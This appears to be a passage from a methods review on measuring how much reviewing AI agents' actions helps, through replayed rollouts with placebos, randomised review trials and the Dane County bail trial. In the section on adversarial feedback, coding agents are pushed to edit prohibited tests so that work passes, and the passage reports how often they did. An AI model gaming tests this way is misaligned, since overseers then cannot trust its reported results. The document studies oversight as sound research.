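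Qwen 3.8 Flash produced 18 of the 25 successful controls and none of the failures. A supervisor that recognised its style could have scored well without understanding the work, by leaving Qwen's runs alone and intervening in all the others. To check for this, Canale and Soulis added six successes from the other agents, which four of the five supervisors reviewed. A supervisor relying on style should have raised more false alarms on the other agents' successes than on Qwen's. Instead, the supervisors raised false alarms in 5 of 59 reviews (8%) of the other agents' successes and 16 of 90 (18%) of Qwen's. Removing every Qwen run also left the order of the supervisors unchanged.

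This makes the shortcut unlikely, although the 59 reviews cover only 13 runs. A stronger test would use equal numbers of successes and failures from each agent. The researchers say this would be costly because weaker agents rarely succeed reliably enough to pass the filter.

The live scores also depend on the share of runs heading for failure, which was 71% in the benchmark. If that share were 5%, and GPT-6.1 Sol kept the same effects and false-alarm rate, its net score would fall from 18.1 points to about 0.7.

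Failures that repeat reliably may become harder to find as agents improve. The researchers looked for them in 210 attempts by Qwen 3.8 Flash, and only three tasks qualified. When they replayed those three, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time without help. A strong agent may succeed at most tasks it was recorded failing when it is rerun without a correction, so a correction tested without a placebo will nearly always look successful.

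### Other ways of using replay

The success rate of uncorrected reruns varies widely between settings. Luan and colleagues studied 536 failed runs by teams of web-browsing agents. Restarting the task, with up to three attempts, repaired only 6.90% of them. The 536 failures came from 600 original runs, so most of the tasks were probably too hard for these agents.

SymTrace replays the log up to a chosen step and then lets the agents continue live. A single intervention at a step that a model had flagged as suspicious repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for one at a random step. A strict placebo would repeat the original action at the step where the correction took place, which neither the rerun nor the random-step intervention does. The comparison with random steps still suggests that knowing where and how to intervene matters, though it can't separate the effect of the choice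 of step from that of the advice the agents received there.

A rerun can succeed without fixing the original problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never found the weather records, but in one rerun they gave 30% as the answer, based on general knowledge, and the checker accepted it.

Several methods accept a correction after very few rollouts. As Liao and Liang describe them, CausalFlow requires one success and DoVer, a debugging method for teams of agents, requires two out of three. *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. If the agent would succeed half the time anyway, a useless correction passes the CausalFlow and DoVer tests 50% of the time and the *VERSE* test 25% of the time.

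Liao and Liang tested CausalFlow's and DoVer's rules, along with a rule that picks the earliest step where a single replay succeeds. On failures that some correction was known to help, choosing corrections by these rules instead of by average gain over many rollouts lowered the expected gain in the agent's success rate by 23 to 58 points. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, the agent's original action succeeded in half of all reruns. When the researchers split that agent's rollouts in half, 50% of the labels based on one half did not replicate in the other.

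They also found that the best correction depends on which agent has to continue from it. They trained a small model on corrections that had worked for it, then used the trained version's rollouts to choose corrections for the original. This lowered the expected gain by 55 to 60 points compared with using the original's own rollouts. After training, the model no longer needed a correction at 73–82% of the places where the original had needed one. A company that updates its agent should therefore run new placebo rollouts before it reuses old corrections as training labels.

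## Randomly assigning review during a run

Rollouts need a state that researchers can save and restore, and many live systems don't have one. A company can still measure the effect of review in these systems by randomly choosing which actions go to a reviewer.

### A coin toss at every decision point

The design comes from research on health apps. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials*, describe HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. The app has five decision points a day, or 210 per person over the 42-day trial, and at each one it sends a walking suggestion with a probability of 40%. The researchers can then compare how far people walk in the next hour when the app sends a suggestion and when it doesn't. Klasnja and colleagues call this a *micro-randomised trial* because the app randomises again at every decision point.

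In the version for agents, the software records the history and the proposed action before each eligible call runs. It then assigns review with a known probability:

P(R = 1 | history = h) = e(h)

R is 1 if the call goes to a reviewer and 0 if it runs directly. The researcher chooses e(h), the probability of review given history h, which can differ between histories as long as the software records it. Nothing else, including the difficulty of the task or emails that only the supervisor has read, can affect the assignment. Among calls with the same recorded history, those sent to review and those run directly therefore have the same prospects on average before any review takes place, and nobody has to restore a state.

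In the database example, suppose half of the 1,000 writes are randomly assigned to reviewers, who intervene on 5% of clean writes and 80% of troubled ones, as before. On average, each half contains 400 clean writes and 100 troubled ones. Review raises the success rate from 78% to 81.2%, a gain of 3.2 points. The reviewers intervene on 100 of the 500 writes they see. If approving a write changes nothing, each intervention adds 16 points on average (3.2 / 0.2), which is the correct figure for the writes they choose, compared with −29 in the original log.

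The coin flip determines which writes are reviewed, but the reviewer still chooses where to intervene. An analyst who compares only writes within the reviewed half, the 100 that drew an intervention (58% succeed) against the 400 that were approved (87%), therefore gets −29 points again. If a busy reviewer skips some of the assigned calls, the analyst still has to compare the groups as the coin flip formed them, because the skipped calls may have been the hardest.

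### Why not randomise whole runs?

A company could instead randomly assign each run to have either every call reviewed or none. This gives a valid estimate of the whole policy's effect, but it doesn't show which reviews were responsible for that effect.

Comparisons partway through the run would also be unsafe because, as Klasnja and colleagues point out, randomising at the start does not protect them from confounding. For example, runs still in trouble after an early review may have harder tasks than troubled runs that had no early review. Randomising again at the later decision point avoids this problem because the comparison is then between runs with the same past, including any earlier reviews.

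Repeated randomisation can also reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Klasnja and colleagues calculate that HeartSteps could detect a small effect (a tenth of a standard deviation) with only 43 people, partly because each person supplies many comparisons. Agent trials gain less from this because all the reviews in a run usually share one final result, whereas each HeartSteps walking suggestion has its own outcome an hour later. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends the analysis to long-term outcomes, such as a final result, which earlier techniques for trials with repeated randomisation did not cover.

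### Three effects of the same review

Sawarni and colleagues apply the design to agents and define three quantities that are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical example, a shop's agent misreads an order number and makes three calls with it: it looks up the order, checks the refund terms and proposes the cancellation. If a reviewer sees any of these calls, they notice the mistake and the run succeeds. Otherwise, the run fails.

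The *effect with random later review* is how much reviewing one call changes the success rate when coin tosses still decide the later reviews. Reviewing the first call guarantees success. If it isn't reviewed, the run still succeeds if at least one of the next two calls is, which has a 75% chance of happening, so the effect is +25 points.

The *effect with no later review* is the difference in success rate between reviewing the first call and not reviewing it, when all later calls run directly. Success is certain with the review and impossible without it, so the effect is +100 percentage points.

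The *policy gain* compares applying a rule throughout the run with never reviewing anything. For the rule "review every order call", the gain is also +100 points.

If π is the rule for later reviews, both effects of a single review have the form:

b(h; π) = E[ Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | history = h ]

The table gives both effects at each of the three calls, averaged over the earlier coin tosses.

| | First call | Second call | Third call | Sum |
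|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later reviews random | +25 | +25 | +25 | +75 |
| No later review | +100 | +50 | +25 | +175 |

Neither sum equals the policy gain of 100. When later calls are reviewed at random, each call gets little credit because another review often catches the same mistake. When later calls aren't reviewed, the first call gets full credit, and the second and third get the same credit again in every run where the earlier coins came up "no review". Review can also change which calls the agent makes. If a correction at the first call makes the second unnecessary, a sum would include the effect of reviewing a call that never happens under the policy.

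The effect with random later review also depends on the trial's review rate. If the trial reviewed 10% of calls instead of half, reviews of the later calls would catch the mistake only 19% of the time, and the effect at the first call would be +81 points instead of +25. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) describes such effects as excursions from the trial's protocol. An estimate from a trial that reviewed many calls may therefore not apply to a company that reviews few.

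### Estimating the effect of one review

For the effect with random later review, Sawarni and colleagues use inverse propensity weighting plus outcome predictions, the doubly robust method described earlier. They divide the runs into five parts and train a model on four of them to predict the final outcome with review, m₁(h), and without it, m₀(h). They then score each decision point in the remaining part, and repeat until every part has had its turn:

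D = m₁(h) − m₀(h) + (R / e(h)) × (Y − m₁(h)) − ((1 − R) / (1 − e(h))) × (Y − m₀(h))

For instance, a call might have a predicted chance of success of 80% with review and 70% without, and a review probability of one half. If the call went to a reviewer and the run succeeded, the score is 0.1 + 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If the run failed instead, the score is −1.5. Single scores are very noisy, but their average over all cancellations estimates the effect of reviewing a cancellation.

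The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are useless, because the researchers set the propensities themselves, and accurate predictions make it more precise. Decision points in the same run share an outcome, so the researchers add up the scores within each run before calculating the confidence interval.

### Removing later reviews

The other two quantities run into the problem that made weights unstable in long runs, since few recorded runs follow the rule in question. Sawarni and colleagues use *g-estimation*, which removes the effects of later reviews from the outcomes, starting at the end of the run. In the example with the misread order number, it works like this:

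1. Compare runs with and without a review at the third call. Where there was no earlier review, it raises success from 0% to 100%. Where there was one, it changes nothing.
2. Subtract that effect from the outcome of every run that received it. A run that succeeded only because of the third review now counts as a failure.
3. Compare runs with and without a review at the second call, using the corrected outcomes. Where the first call had no review, the effect is again 100 points. Subtract it in the same way.
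4. Compare runs with and without a review at the first call. Before the corrections, success was 100% with it and 75% without. It is now 100% and 0%, which gives the effect with no later review.

To find the value of a whole policy, the researchers adjust each run's outcome wherever the policy and the coin disagree:

V(π) = average over runs of [ Y + Σₜ (π(hₜ) − Rₜ) × b(hₜ; π) ]

Here π(hₜ) is 1 if the policy would review that call and 0 if it wouldn't. In the example, 87.5% of the trial's runs succeed, since one in eight gets no review. For "never review", the formula subtracts 87.5 points, which gives a success rate of 0%. For "review every order call", it adds 12.5 points for the runs that had no review, which gives 100%. The policy gain is therefore 100 points.

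With real data, nobody can estimate a separate effect for every history, so the researchers use a *structural nested mean model*, which treats the effect of review as a weighted sum of recorded features. For one of the experiments, the 24 features include the tool the agent proposes to use, whether an earlier call returned an error, and whether an earlier review changed a proposal. The weights differ between four stages of the run, such as before and after the agent identifies the customer.

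If the model omits something important, the estimate can be far off even when the coin tosses are valid. Suppose that, in the example, an analyst left earlier reviews out of the model and assumed that reviewing a given call always had the same effect. Working backwards would then give +25 points for the first call instead of +100, and a policy gain of 75 instead of 100.

Random assignment guarantees that, given a run's history, review is independent of how the run would turn out with or without it. It also guarantees that review and no review are both possible after every eligible history. Sawarni and colleagues still have to assume that review in one run doesn't affect other runs, which is reasonable when a model reviews each call afresh in a simulation. But a person carries fatigue from one run into the next, so reviewing more calls in one run could make her less careful in another. The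 estimated effect would then apply only to the workload she had during the trial.

### What the agent trials found

Sawarni and colleagues ran experiments on three existing benchmarks, without human reviewers. In the two experiments on tool calls, GPT-6 Luna was the reviewer, and review was always assigned with probability one half.

| | τ-bench Retail | ToolSandbox | ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
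| Setting | Customer service for an online shop | Tasks on a simulated phone | Coding problems, some with contradictory tests |
| Agents | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.5 Flash |
| The coin chose between | Review and direct execution | Review and direct execution | Adversarial and neutral feedback |
| Runs | 2,280 per agent | 3,096 per agent | 1,218 |
| Outcome | Task success | Score with partial credit | Breaking the rules |

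In the shop, GPT-6 Luna reviewed proposed calls using the store's rules and the conversation, but couldn't look anything up in the database. It could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. With GPT-5 nano as the agent, review raised task success for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The intervals for this effect were above zero for cancelling an order and changing its items, but included zero for changing the payment method.

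Reviewing Claude Haiku 5.5's read calls had almost no benefit overall. But reviewing the calls that fetched a customer's account details had a positive effect, with an interval above zero. A manager who looked only at the overall figure would have dropped these reviews along with the useless ones.

The researchers also tested their model by trying nine review policies in 456 new runs each. One policy reviewed every call that fetched order details and nothing else. Both the new runs and the randomised data gave all nine policies a positive estimated gain over never reviewing. For eight of the nine, the new result fell within the model's 95% interval. This is encouraging, but a difference between two sets of 456 runs can have a margin of error of about ±6.5 points, so the test could miss moderate errors in the model.

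It is stronger evidence than the near match between the model's estimates and those of the weighting method when later review is random. A constant review probability should produce that match even if the model is wrong, so the match doesn't show that the model can be trusted for other review policies.

The phone experiment covered 33 tools in 49 overlapping groups. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls about time and calculations added an estimated 1.8 points to the score (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing the calls that build a timestamp from a date and time added an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). With 49 groups, two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if review had no effect, and the researchers didn't correct for this. The timestamp result also stands out partly because it is large, so a repeat would probably find a smaller effect. Sawarni and colleagues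 suggest using such estimates to choose targets for new trials.

There is less evidence about where review does harm. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that it may lower performance at some decision points, but they don't identify a tool for which it clearly does. The agent rarely converted seconds into hours and minutes, and the intervals for that tool included both large benefits and large losses. Review could do harm, for example, when the agent proposed several calls at once. The reviewer could either approve them all or replace the whole batch with a single call, so correcting one call would also remove the others, even if they were right.

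### When the intervention is an attack

The coding experiment used the same design and was intended to measure harm. The agent could submit code up to six times. After each of the first five failed attempts, a coin flip determined whether the agent received a neutral note or one encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited.

After the first failure, the adversarial note raised the rate of rule-breaking by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1). After the fifth, with one attempt left, it raised the rate by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9). These estimates are too imprecise to show that the agent becomes easier to corrupt as it runs out of attempts. If they were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them would run from about −1 to 13 points, which includes zero.

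The mix of runs also changes from one decision point to the next. A run ends when the agent solves the problem, reports that the tests are inconsistent or breaks the rules, so only some runs reach a fifth failure. Problems with contradictory tests have no honest solution, so they probably account for a larger share of the runs that last that long. Randomisation makes comparisons fair within each decision point, but not between decision points.

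Later notes can make the first one look less important, because an agent that gets a neutral note after its first failure may still get up to four adversarial ones. The note after the fifth failure is the last.

The effect of the adversarial note varied more clearly with progress. The note raised rule-breaking by 5.7 points (2.3 to 9.2) when at least 80% of the tests passed, and by 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) when fewer than half did. Here too, the two groups may contain different kinds of problem.

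All of these agents are relatively small models tested on established benchmarks. Sawarni and colleagues don't know whether review would help stronger agents less or just help them in different places.

### A randomised trial with a human decision-maker

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in which people made the decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signature alone. A scoring system recommends one or the other, based on the person's age and criminal history. The trial randomised, for each case, whether the judge saw the recommendation.

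The judge paid some attention to the recommendations. According to the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 version, decisions matched the recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%) when the judge had seen it, and in 659 of 943 (69.9%) when the judge hadn't. But the judge released about 75% of people on a signature in both groups, and the recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions.

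A bail decision is unnecessary if the person would have committed no new crime if released. Because of selective labels, nobody can count these decisions in either group, but randomisation makes it possible to measure the difference between the two counts.

To see how, imagine 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 610 |
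| Released, new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail, outcome of release unknown | 250 | 260 |

Because the groups were formed at random, both contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, apart from random variation. The judge released 10 more of these people in the group with recommendations, so that group must have 10 fewer unnecessary bail decisions. It also has 20 fewer releases that ended in a new crime, for a total of 30 fewer mistakes. We can calculate this difference without knowing how many of the 250 or 260 people on bail would have offended.

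A company could copy this design by showing a monitor's warning to the reviewer for a random half of the proposed actions. If the log shows which approved actions caused harm, the company can calculate how much the warning changes the number of needless rejections. The warning must influence the outcome only through the decision to approve or reject. That condition fails if the reviewer pastes the warning into her explanation and the agent uses it to find a better route. (The trial with the judge has the same requirement: the person under arrest must not react to the recommendation.)

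The trial had no group in which the scoring system decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate bounds on how it would have performed. By those bounds, it would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The language model Llama 3 also did worse than the judge in this way. These results come from 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method until the full data are ready.

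The judge also decided cases in both groups. A reviewer who learns from the recommendations may apply the lesson to later cases that come without a recommendation, which would make the groups look more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make their assumption of no such spillover more believable.

### Random review or branching?

Branching gives a more precise estimate for the same number of interventions. In the database example, randomly reviewing half of the 1,000 writes would estimate the effect per intervention with a margin of about ±25 points. Rerunning the 200 interventions in the original log would give a margin of about ±10 points. Most random reviews end in approval and reveal little about interventions, but every branch starts from an actual intervention. With enough rollouts, branching can also examine one particular rejection, while a randomised trial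 only estimates averages over groups of calls.

A randomised trial needs no saved states or extra rollouts, but it can use a lot of reviewers' time. If each of 2,280 runs contained ten calls, and each call had a 50% chance of being reviewed, people would review about 11,400 calls, which is 190 hours of work at a minute each. Testing rejected actions by branching takes no extra reviewer time, because the reviewer has already decided.

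The strongest reason to randomise is realism. A company can run the trial in its live service, with its own reviewers and real customers, so it doesn't have to simulate how a customer would reply after a different action. Sawarni and colleagues simulated the customers, phone and reviewers, so they didn't use this advantage.

Live trials are also more dangerous. In a branch, a deletion destroys only an isolated copy, but a deletion randomly assigned to skip review in the live service destroys the real data. Klasnja and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, because a walking suggestion could distract someone who was driving. HeartSteps therefore marks people as unavailable while they are driving and doesn't randomise then. The estimated effect applies only to moments when people were available. Similarly, a company that always reviews deletions can leave them out of the trial,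 but the trial won't measure what those reviews achieve.

### Adding audits at random

A company can keep every compulsory review and still benefit from randomisation by adding further checks at random. What it learns depends on which checks it adds.

| Random addition | What it measures | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Review some calls that would normally run directly | Error rate among these calls, and the effect of reviewing them | Effect of the compulsory reviews |
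| Inspect some of these calls after they have run | Error rate among these calls | Effect of reviewing them in time |
| Give some compulsory reviews to a second person as well | What a second opinion adds | What would happen with no review |
| Show the reviewer a monitor's warning in some compulsory reviews | Effect of the warning | What would happen with no review |

Measuring error rates takes far fewer audits than measuring effects. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls that would normally run without review, and people review a random 500 before they run. If they find 15 errors, the estimated total is 300, with a 95% interval of roughly 170 to 490, which is precise enough to show whether the rules let too many errors through.

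If correcting an error rescues the run half the time, these reviews raise the success rate by 1.5 points on average. With a success rate of about 80%, the margin of error on that estimate would be around ±3.6 points, so the company couldn't tell the benefit from zero. Detecting it reliably would take about 5,600 audits, even with many more unaudited calls for comparison.

The audits should look like any other review. A reviewer who knows that the rules would have let a call through may assume it is safe and read it less carefully, which would make both the error rate and the benefit look too small.

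As with the sample of unflagged actions, the log has to include each call's probability of selection. It should also include the result of the draw, so that an analyst can tell whether staff replaced a dull audit with a more interesting one.
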